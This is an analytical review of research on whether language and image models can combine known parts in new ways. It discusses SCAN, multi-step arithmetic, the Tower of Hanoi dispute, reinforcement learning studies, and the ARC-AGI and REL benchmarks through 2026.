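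For images, the weak form of premise 3 still holds but the strong form does not. The failures have changed since 2022, when DALL-E 2 failed almost four times in five on prompts with two random objects and one relation. The GenOlympiad prompts have a median length of 169 words, and many depend on exact counts, geometry or physics as well as on combining objects. Failures are still easy to collect for someone who knows what kinds of prompts to try. Hu and colleagues started with about 1,600 task ideas, most of them from an AI model, and half remained after a selection meant to remove the easy ones. This is consistent with Marcus's prediction that clear counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, a little over a year from now.

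## Language models and new combinations of known steps

Premise 3 is harder to judge for text than for images, because a language model can reach a correct answer either by combining the parts of the question or by reusing a memorized answer to a similar question. To distinguish these, researchers use tests of compositional generalization, which present familiar words or steps in new combinations.

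### From SCAN to language models

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of about 20,000 short commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. When they chose the training commands at random, their recurrent networks got more than 99% of the remaining commands right. In another test, they trained the networks on "jump" by itself and on "walk twice", "look twice" and many similar commands, but held back every longer command that contained "jump". The best network got only about 1% of the held-back commands right. The networks also did badly on commands that required more actions than any command in training.

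Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen followed in 2020 with COGS, a test in which a network turns English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in the training sentences, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but as an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Networks scored 96 to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16 to 35% on the new combinations.

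In 2023, Lake and Baroni largely overcame the failure they had reported in 2018, using a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard Transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own rules, so that memorizing one did not help with the next. People took the same kind of test. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "lug fep" should mean three of whatever "lug" means. People and the network both gave the expected answer about 80% of the time, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistake. With suitable training, the network also solved SCAN's "jump" test almost perfectly, but it still failed when answers had to be longer than in training or sentences had a new structure. This supports the reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn that a network can become systematic through training.

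In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a large language model to break each SCAN command into simpler ones and translate those in order. With 14 examples in its prompt, the model got at least 99% of SCAN's length test right. But SCAN had been on the web for four years by then, so the model may have been trained on the commands.

In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage and suggest a way to avoid it. They show a model all the examples and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. A model that has worked out how the parts combine can write a short program, while one that hasn't must list the examples one by one.

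In Xu and colleagues' task, a string of four letters determines a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells and has two possible values, so there are 16 strings. The researchers varied whether a letter controls a row, a square block, a column or four random cells. They generated 30 rules for each arrangement, so the rules are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. A program scores 100 if it is correct and treats each letter separately, and 0 if it does no better than a list.

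| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |

The second model in each pair is a reasoning model. OpenAI released these versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini less than six months apart, in August 2024 and January 2025. The gain seems to come more from training in reasoning than from the passage of time, because R1 is two months older than this version of DeepSeek-V3.

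For random cells, o3-mini's programs gave the right grid for almost every string, but they used 318 entries on average, compared with 320 for a plain list and 40 for the shortest correct program. In effect, o3-mini had written the kind of dictionary that Hupkes and colleagues described, which gives correct answers without using the parts. The underlying rule is equally simple in all four arrangements, so the models' difficulty was in finding it when the cells were scattered.

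### Problems with many steps

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems with many steps that depend on one another. To multiply 6 by 38, for instance, one multiplies 6 by 8 to get 48, writes down the 8 and carries the 4, then multiplies 6 by 3 and adds the 4, which gives 228. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but very few products of two four-digit numbers. Its accuracy also fell as the problems grew on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on the task of choosing numbers from a list so that no two are neighbors and their sum is as large as possible. Further training on a huge number of small multiplication problems made GPT-3 nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but hardly helped with larger ones.

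Dziri and colleagues represented each calculation as a graph of its steps and searched the training data for parts of that graph. Models were more likely to get a problem right if the training data contained those parts. On this account, a model combines matching fragments of solutions it has seen, without learning the general procedure, and fails when the training data lacks matching fragments.

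Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different cause. At each step of a long calculation, a model should attend to a few digits and ignore the rest. They suggest that its attention is always slightly off, and that these small errors accumulate until the model picks a wrong digit. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If there are two ways to go wrong, accuracy on a task of length c is

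1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

When r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply without any change in how the model works.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included multiplication and the problem about neighboring numbers, for which they put the full method in the prompt. The formula fitted well in almost every case. The clearest exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic. They suspected that it used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted once they prescribed a method.

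A good fit does not prove the cause, since the researchers chose the two numbers separately for each model and task and did not observe the errors inside the models. A further experiment is more persuasive. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that every digit carried a label for its place. Flash then outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This would be expected if the model can multiply but mixes up which digit is which, a kind of binding failure. The erratic performance on addition suggests that Dziri and colleagues may still be right about some cases.

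### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a much more public dispute over the same question in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder one piece at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving eight disks means moving the top seven to the third peg, moving the largest, and moving the seven back on top of it, so every solution contains the solutions for smaller stacks. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves.

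On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

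In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

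Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. His clearest point was that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which makes the puzzle impossible, and had counted the models' answers as failures. The team later dropped those cases but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward.

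Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching the limit on answer length, or stopping early because they expected to reach it. But at his own estimate of ten tokens (fragments of text) per move, an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. A model that merely stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

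Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. Writing such a program requires stating the general rule, which is more than matching fragments of a move list. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Apple's team compares a model that uses such tools to a student who gives an exam problem to mathematical software.

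In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the point about answer length directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from where the last had ended. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four disks onward, and often got stuck in endless loops of moving disks back and forth. But when the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. How hard a puzzle is for a model evidently depends on more than the number of moves.

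Apple's team found that giving models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The method should have helped if the models' problem was finding a solution, but not much if it was carrying out hundreds of steps without an error. Raju and Netrapalli also tested models on ten disks, scrambling the labels to rule out memorized solutions and giving the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy fell along the curve they had predicted. The Tower of Hanoi results are therefore much better evidence that the models of 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures than that they could not combine steps at all.

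Newer models did better, but still struggled with harder problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. The models were accurate on easy versions, but beyond some level of difficulty their accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. Skill at one type of puzzle did not carry over to others.

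Utsho and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if models were really reasoning and collapse if they were matching patterns, so they took the sudden drops as evidence of pattern matching. The inference is weak because, by their own calculation, even a model with a small, constant chance of error per move would collapse as solutions got longer. A better argument for their view is that skills did not carry over between puzzles. Both companies have since released newer models, which the study does not cover.

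### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model trained this way on separate skills learns to combine them.

He and colleagues used operations on lists, trees and other ways of storing data. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 4, 3, because programmers count positions from zero. A combined task might then require the model to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

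Practice on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences, while practice on sequences improved performance on both. The difference was modest when a sequence repeated one operation and larger when it mixed insertions with deletions. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on mixed sequences.

The difference was largest on problems that branch, where a model has to work out several results separately and then merge them. All versions of the model were almost perfect on single steps, but on whole problems the version trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero. The version trained on whole problems did much better, but it also declined sharply as the problems got longer.

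He and colleagues give a mathematical explanation. Errors add up over a long sequence, and a sequence also leads to situations that rarely or never occur in single-step training. In a branching problem, for example, several steps may be ready at once. A model trained only on single steps has no training in choosing between them, so even perfect accuracy on those steps doesn't guarantee that it can solve the whole problem.

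*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this finding. The researchers trained models to apply chains of operations to strings of letters. They distinguish skills, such as reversing a string, from routing, meaning which earlier result a step uses. When they left a skill or a type of routing out of reinforcement learning, practicing it on its own was not enough, and the models needed practice with combinations that included it. The models generalized best when they first imitated worked examples covering every skill and type of routing, then practiced new combinations through reinforcement learning.

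A model can master every part of a problem and still be unable to put the parts together. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that nothing in a network's design rules this out. The right practice helps, and some of the resulting ability carries over to longer problems and new combinations, but less of it carries over to new skills. Practice on sequences helped only modestly when He and colleagues' test problems required an untrained skill, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a tree.

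Neither experiment shows how well frontier models combine skills. He and colleagues excluded models already heavily trained in reasoning. Companies often train their agents on whole programming jobs, which are combined tasks, so frontier models may have much smaller gaps than the small models in these experiments.

### Many tasks in one prompt

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) tested a frontier model, Claude Opus 5, and seven open models. For each model, the researchers kept only the tasks it had solved in all three attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks in one prompt, without changing them or making them depend on one another. To avoid counting lucky successes, they measured each model's accuracy on single tasks in separate runs.

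All eight models lost accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With ten questions in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. Most answers used less than a quarter of the text the models could handle at once, so the models were not reaching their length limits. Accuracy did not fall on two sets of questions that need little reasoning.

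The likely cause is that the models think less about each task when there are more of them. Li and colleagues labeled the tasks so that they could count the tokens of reasoning each one received. If T(k) is the number of tokens for one task among k, the pattern is roughly

T(k)/T(1) = k^m

where m had a median of −0.54. With ten tasks, each then gets 10^−0.54, or about 29%, of the reasoning it would get alone. Short and long tasks lose about the same share. An easy task can afford this, because the model was doing more work than it needed, but a task that needs long reasoning is then likely to fail.

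Each model tended to fail on the same tasks regardless of what it had to solve alongside them, though these tasks differed between models. Li and colleagues could therefore put robust tasks in large groups and fragile ones in small groups or alone. Excluding one set of competition math problems, this grouping saved 43% of the tokens on average with no loss of accuracy. For Claude Opus 5 on the science questions, it saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The researchers measured reasoning length per task only in the open models, so the evidence about the cause is weaker for Claude.

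Despite the paper's title, the experiment measures how a model handles a heavy workload, not composition in the sense that matters for premise 3. No task's answer feeds into another, and the model does not have to keep track of who does what to whom. Defenders of AI systems can explain these errors as Fodor and Pylyshyn explained human ones, because the models solve the same tasks when given one at a time.

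When tasks share a prompt, performance depends on the kind of task as well as the workload. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for cleaning and labeling data, includes instructions with several parts. Models got worse at removing personal information when they had to satisfy several conditions at once. But when they had to find, classify and correct false statements, combining the steps lowered performance only slightly, because most of the difficulty was already in the finer steps.

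### Harnesses that divide the work

If a crowded prompt makes a model less accurate, software can give it less to process at a time. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long text outside the model. The model writes programs to search the text or cut it into pieces, and these programs can call further copies of the model, each with a short prompt. The aim is for every copy to get a familiar kind of problem even when the whole task is new.

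Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, its results on the long versions closely followed its results on the short ones. Without the harness, it improved much less on the long versions than on the short ones. Strategies also carried over between subjects. With the harness, practice at finding texts in a similar writing style helped the model find similar math problems.

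Zhang and colleagues then trained a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, mostly by having it imitate about 8,000 examples of how to divide up a task. On eight difficult benchmarks, it averaged 30.5 alone, 46.1 with the harness, and 58.5 with both the harness and the training. The harness helps only a model that can use it well. Without this training, Qwen3-30B scored 22.6 alone and 15.3 in the same harness.

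The training gains are less general than they appear from the averages. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the practice tasks after studying separate examples from each benchmark's task family, so the model being trained practiced strategies chosen to suit the benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model only on the six short tasks from their earlier experiment, its average on the eight benchmarks rose by just 2.4 points.

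The last experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of combining known abilities. They took 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four, in which a correct answer unlocked the next task. If each task had been as easy in a chain as alone, the model would have finished about 90% of the chains, but it finished 55.2%. They then trained it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting this strategy in the prompt without the extra training lowered the figure from 55.2% to 47.2%.

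The study uses a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, only for comparison in the experiment on longer tasks. The chains therefore do not measure how often the best models fail when solving several familiar problems in a row.

Zhang and colleagues call their harness neurosymbolic, which is also the term for the mixture of networks and explicit programs that Marcus recommends. He could fairly say that their results support him, since the same model generalizes much better with a program to organize its work. But the network wrote those programs itself and got better at writing them through training, so the ability to break up a problem was at least partly its own.

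### What has changed and what has not

The strong form of premise 3 is false for text as well as for images. Networks no longer fail on "jump twice". On newly generated grid rules, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 96 out of 100 in under six months, at least when each letter controlled a row.

Models still fail mainly on problems that are longer than their training examples or have an unfamiliar structure. Lake and Baroni's network failed on both kinds in 2023, and in September 2026 small models still did poorly when a problem branched or was much longer than those in training. Training on combinations reduces these failures but does not eliminate them.

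The weak form, that performance is still unreliable on new combinations, has less direct support for text than for images. Researchers run most controlled tests on small open models because they can choose the training data. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points lower on joined questions, but those questions did not require it to combine anything. To measure how reliably the leading models of late 2026 combine skills, researchers would have to test them on dependent steps in arrangements new to the models and compare the results with the same steps done separately.

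## Tests of relations and abstract patterns

Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi test whether a model can carry out a procedure that people already know. Psychologists who study reasoning more often show a person a few examples of a rule, then ask them to work out the rule and apply it to something new. Researchers have given language models several tests of this kind since 2023, and scores on some have risen very quickly.

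### Analogies between strings of letters

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced a small test of analogy in 1984. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", how should "pqrs" change? Most people answer "pqrt" because they infer that the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) points out that "pqrd" also fits if the rule is to replace the last letter with "d".

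In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy problems, including letter strings and number grids modeled on Raven's matrices. GPT-3 had no special training for such problems, so they concluded that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text. Holyoak probably didn't set a low standard for this ability, since he had argued in 2008 that reasoning about relations separates people from other animals.

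Critics replied that GPT-3 must have seen the ordinary alphabet, and exercises based on it, many times. *Response* (2023) repeated the letter-string test with a made-up alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested people and several GPT models with shuffled alphabets and with symbols. Suppose the alphabet begins m, q, b, t, f, k, z. If "mqb" changes to "mqt", then "tfk" should change to "tfz", but a solver who uses the usual alphabet will answer "tfl". On simple problems, people did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the familiar one, but the models did much worse. On more complicated problems, people and models both did badly with any alphabet.

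Webb and colleagues had a different explanation, which they tested in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). To find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, a model has to locate a letter in the list and count from there, and language models are bad at counting. The researchers therefore let GPT-4 write and run short programs. It did about as well as people with this help and significantly worse without it. GPT-4 still had to work out the rule before it could write a useful program, so this is good evidence that it could find the relation and that its failures came from counting, a simpler skill.

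Counting may not explain every such failure. The experiment with children compared 42 seven- to nine-year-olds, 62 adults and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. All of them solved the same problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of ten invented symbols. The children and adults easily carried the rules over to the new alphabets, but the models did not, even though the list of ten symbols left little to count.

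### A puzzle of the ARC kind

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced a harder test of the same type in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help much.

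In a made-up puzzle, every grid is three by three cells, with one red cell in a corner and a blue or green cell in the center.

| | Center | Red cell before | Red cell after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue | Top left | Top right |
| Example 2 | Blue | Bottom left | Bottom right |
| Example 3 | Green | Top left | Bottom left |
| Example 4 | Green | Bottom left | Top left |
| Test | Green | Top right | ? |

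Example 1 alone could show a quarter turn, but a quarter turn in the same direction would move the red cell in Example 2 to the top left. A left-to-right flip fits both examples. The green examples fit a top-to-bottom flip, so the answer to the test is bottom right. The red cell does not start at the top right in any of the examples, so the solver cannot copy an answer and has to work out which flip goes with which color.

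With only one kind of flip, this puzzle would resemble the easier ones in ARC-AGI-1. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 wanted more puzzles in which several rules interact, or in which one part of the grid determines what happens to another. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes the second version as targeting compositional complexity. The test is therefore close to the subject of premise 3, although the puzzles also require skill at recognizing shapes and symmetry.

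### From 3% to 96%

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years. During a 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, but nobody won the $600,000 grand prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organizers' report, described this as strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist. Shortly afterward, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 did so well on the puzzles that the organizers saw the need for a harder version. ARC Prize's *Results*, a page of official scores, now lists ten models or model families at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems.

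Chollet and colleagues introduced the replacement in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. People with no special training had solved every puzzle. In that year's contest, 1,455 teams submitted more than 15,000 entries, and the best scored 24%. Among commercial systems, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its attempts repeatedly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at 50 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

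This is a very large gain in 18 months, on puzzles that the organizers chose because they were hard for machines but not for people. It is also hard to explain by contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, because ARC Prize keeps the puzzles for its official scores off the web. Companies can still train their models on many similar puzzles, and this may account for much of the gain, but a model that improves this way has learned something that carries over to new puzzles.

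A model can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues examined this in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles, each built around a basic concept such as "inside" or "same". They asked o3 and other reasoning models to state the rule as well as draw the grid. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. For instance, a model might keep the shape whose color has the highest code number when the intended rule is to keep the largest shape. When the models received pictures, their accuracy dropped sharply, although many of the rules they stated were right. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated it for pictures. ARC-AGI-2 scores don't show whether the newest models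 rely on shortcuts more or less than o3 did, because the scores depend only on the grids.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player is given neither instructions nor the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019 and lists the abilities the games require, including exploration, planning and memory. In one game, the player rotates a hub and lengthens or shortens colored arms, but first has to find out which cells on the screen control them.

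The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as it stood at launch:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score squares the ratio of human actions to system actions, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. Beating it earns no more than 100%, and later levels count for more than early ones. Squaring gives a clumsy solution almost as low a score as a failure, so part of the early gap between people and machines came from the formula, but not the main part. ARC Prize planned to stop systems at about five times the human number of actions, and finishing a level at that pace still earns 4%, so models that scored below 1% overall must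 have failed nearly all the later levels.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview highest at 0.37%. The table shows how quickly scores rose. One column gives results with a standard setup that is the same for every company, and the other gives results with settings that each company provides for its own models.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, company's settings |
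|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | – | 0.26% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Skeptics could point to the July row for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 but failed at games that most people can figure out. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called its score on the games scandalously bad but also scandalously good, because the previous OpenAI model had scored only 0.43% three months earlier. He added that the test would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra saturated it in September, at least with OpenAI's own settings.

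ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The median player is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but the result still surprised the organizers, who had expected even an AI system able to finish the games to need far more trial and error than a person.

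In its notes on the game with the hub and the arms, Astra recorded the length of each arm and the position of the hub, matched each control to its screen coordinates, and wrote plans such as extending one arm to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2. This is binding in the sense that matters for premise 3, because a plan that assigned the right lengths to the wrong arms would fail. In a maze game, with a different harness that let it run programs, Astra first wrote code for finding its way, then added parts to handle combat and moving patrols.

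### What the gap between setups means

GPT-6.2 Astra's results differ by 30 points depending on the software around it, mostly because of differences in memory. In the standard setup, the model can carry notes forward but loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's settings keep that reasoning and compress older material when a game gets long.

The results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", but in the standard setup it reached only 62.7% at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both setups, it used about half as many tokens with OpenAI's settings, so in the standard setup it evidently spent much of its effort working out again what it had already understood.

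These settings contain no hints about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. In an experiment from the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had designed by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game, because of the designers' knowledge of it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

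The higher figure is therefore better evidence of whether a model can discover how the parts of an unfamiliar system relate. The lower figure is more informative about whether the model can decide for itself what is worth remembering, which a worker on a long project also has to do. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. The choice of figure makes little difference to the strong form of premise 3. The best score in the standard setup rose from 0.37% in March to 79% in November, so the claim that performance on such tests has not changed is false for abstract patterns too.

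There is stronger evidence for the weak form of the claim, that success is patchy. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and may have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's record score on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Critics who doubt models' compositional ability predict this pattern, though the evidence comes from one game in one person's benchmark, and from a model that preceded GPT-6 Astra.

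Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the new system "pretty impressive" and said its symbolic notes vindicated his long campaign for systems that build explicit models of the world. He considered the ability's robustness the key question and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize partly agrees, calling Astra's results meaningful progress toward generalization but not claiming that Astra is AGI. In ARC Prize's games, the same action always has the same effect and the goal is fixed, which is seldom true of ordinary work.

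### More things to relate at once

ARC puzzles vary in many ways at once, so a wrong answer rarely shows what made the puzzle hard. The REL benchmark, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, varies relational complexity, the number of things a solver must consider together to apply a relation. The REL paper tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 on problems in algebra, biology and chemistry.

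The algebra problems are grids in the style of Raven's matrices, with numbers instead of shapes. In one grid, the first two rows are 723, 38, 761 and 152, 204, 356, and the third is 233, 279 and a gap. The last number in each row is the sum of the others, so the answer is 512. In other grids, some columns are subtracted. The model chooses from eight answers, so guessing would score 12.5% on average. The last three rules in the table apply to stacks of grids (tensors). The scores come from *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, by Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, and are averages over grids or stacks of different sizes.

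| Rule for the missing number | Complexity | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rest of the row | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The previous number plus a fixed amount | 2 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| The one number absent from this row but present in the others | Row length | 54.2% | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| The others in the row, added or subtracted by column | Row length | 16.8% | 23.6% | 28.0% |
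| Sum of four earlier numbers | 4 | 74.2% | 71.6% | 79.2% |
| Sum of five earlier numbers | 5 | 54.2% | 50.8% | 59.4% |
| Sum of its neighbors, keeping the remainder after division by 7 | 6 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 10.6% |

Fesser and colleagues kept the input size fixed and changed only the rule. On 30-by-30 grids, the models still got about 91% right when each number depended on the previous one, but Claude and Gemini did no better than chance when they had to find the missing number. Larger stacks improved results on the sums of four and five numbers, probably because they contain more examples of the rule, so the amount of text does not explain the failures.

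It is less clear whether relational complexity was the problem. Halford and colleagues' measure counts only a task's hardest step under the easiest strategy. A person can find a missing number by ticking off the others one at a time, however long the row is. According to *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*, Claude often considered several possible rules, went around in circles and ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it usually had the right one and almost always found the number. Claude therefore seems to have had more trouble choosing a rule than relating 30 items at once.

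The rule with addition and subtraction can also require a search through combinations of signs. In a grid with nine columns, each of the first eight can be added or subtracted, giving 2⁸, or 256, combinations. With 30 columns there are more than 500 million. A solver can avoid trying them all by treating the rows as equations, but then has to solve a large set of them by hand. Either way, longer rows increase the amount of calculation as well as the number of relations.

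The main text gives the hardest rule a complexity of 6, but the method in the appendix builds each number from four neighbors. If four is correct, the rule is only as complex as one that the same models got right more than 70% of the time. Their failure on the hardest rule must then have another cause, such as having to guess that the numbers are remainders.

### Fifty species and a family tree

In the biology task, a model sees genetic sequences from a group of species, along with their family tree. Some distantly related species share a stretch of sequence that they did not inherit from a common ancestor, and the model must name exactly those species. The basic version has 50 species and sequences of 1,000 letters each. Fesser and colleagues then varied only the number of species that share the stretch.

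The three models' average accuracy was 35% with four such species, 13% with ten and 1% with 25. Depending on the model, the number of species accounted for between 24% and 44% of the differences in accuracy that a statistical analysis could explain. No other factor, including the length of the sequences, accounted for more than 17%.

But accuracy did not fall at every step. It was about 15% with two species and rose to 35% with four, although the researchers describe the decline as consistent and monotonic. Two species in 50 may be harder to notice than four. The *Falsification logbook*, an unsigned recheck of the published figures, also disputes some of the headline numbers. It puts one drop in algebra at 35% rather than 45%, and the drop from five to 20 species at 91% rather than 93%. These corrections are small, and the recheck included no new model runs.

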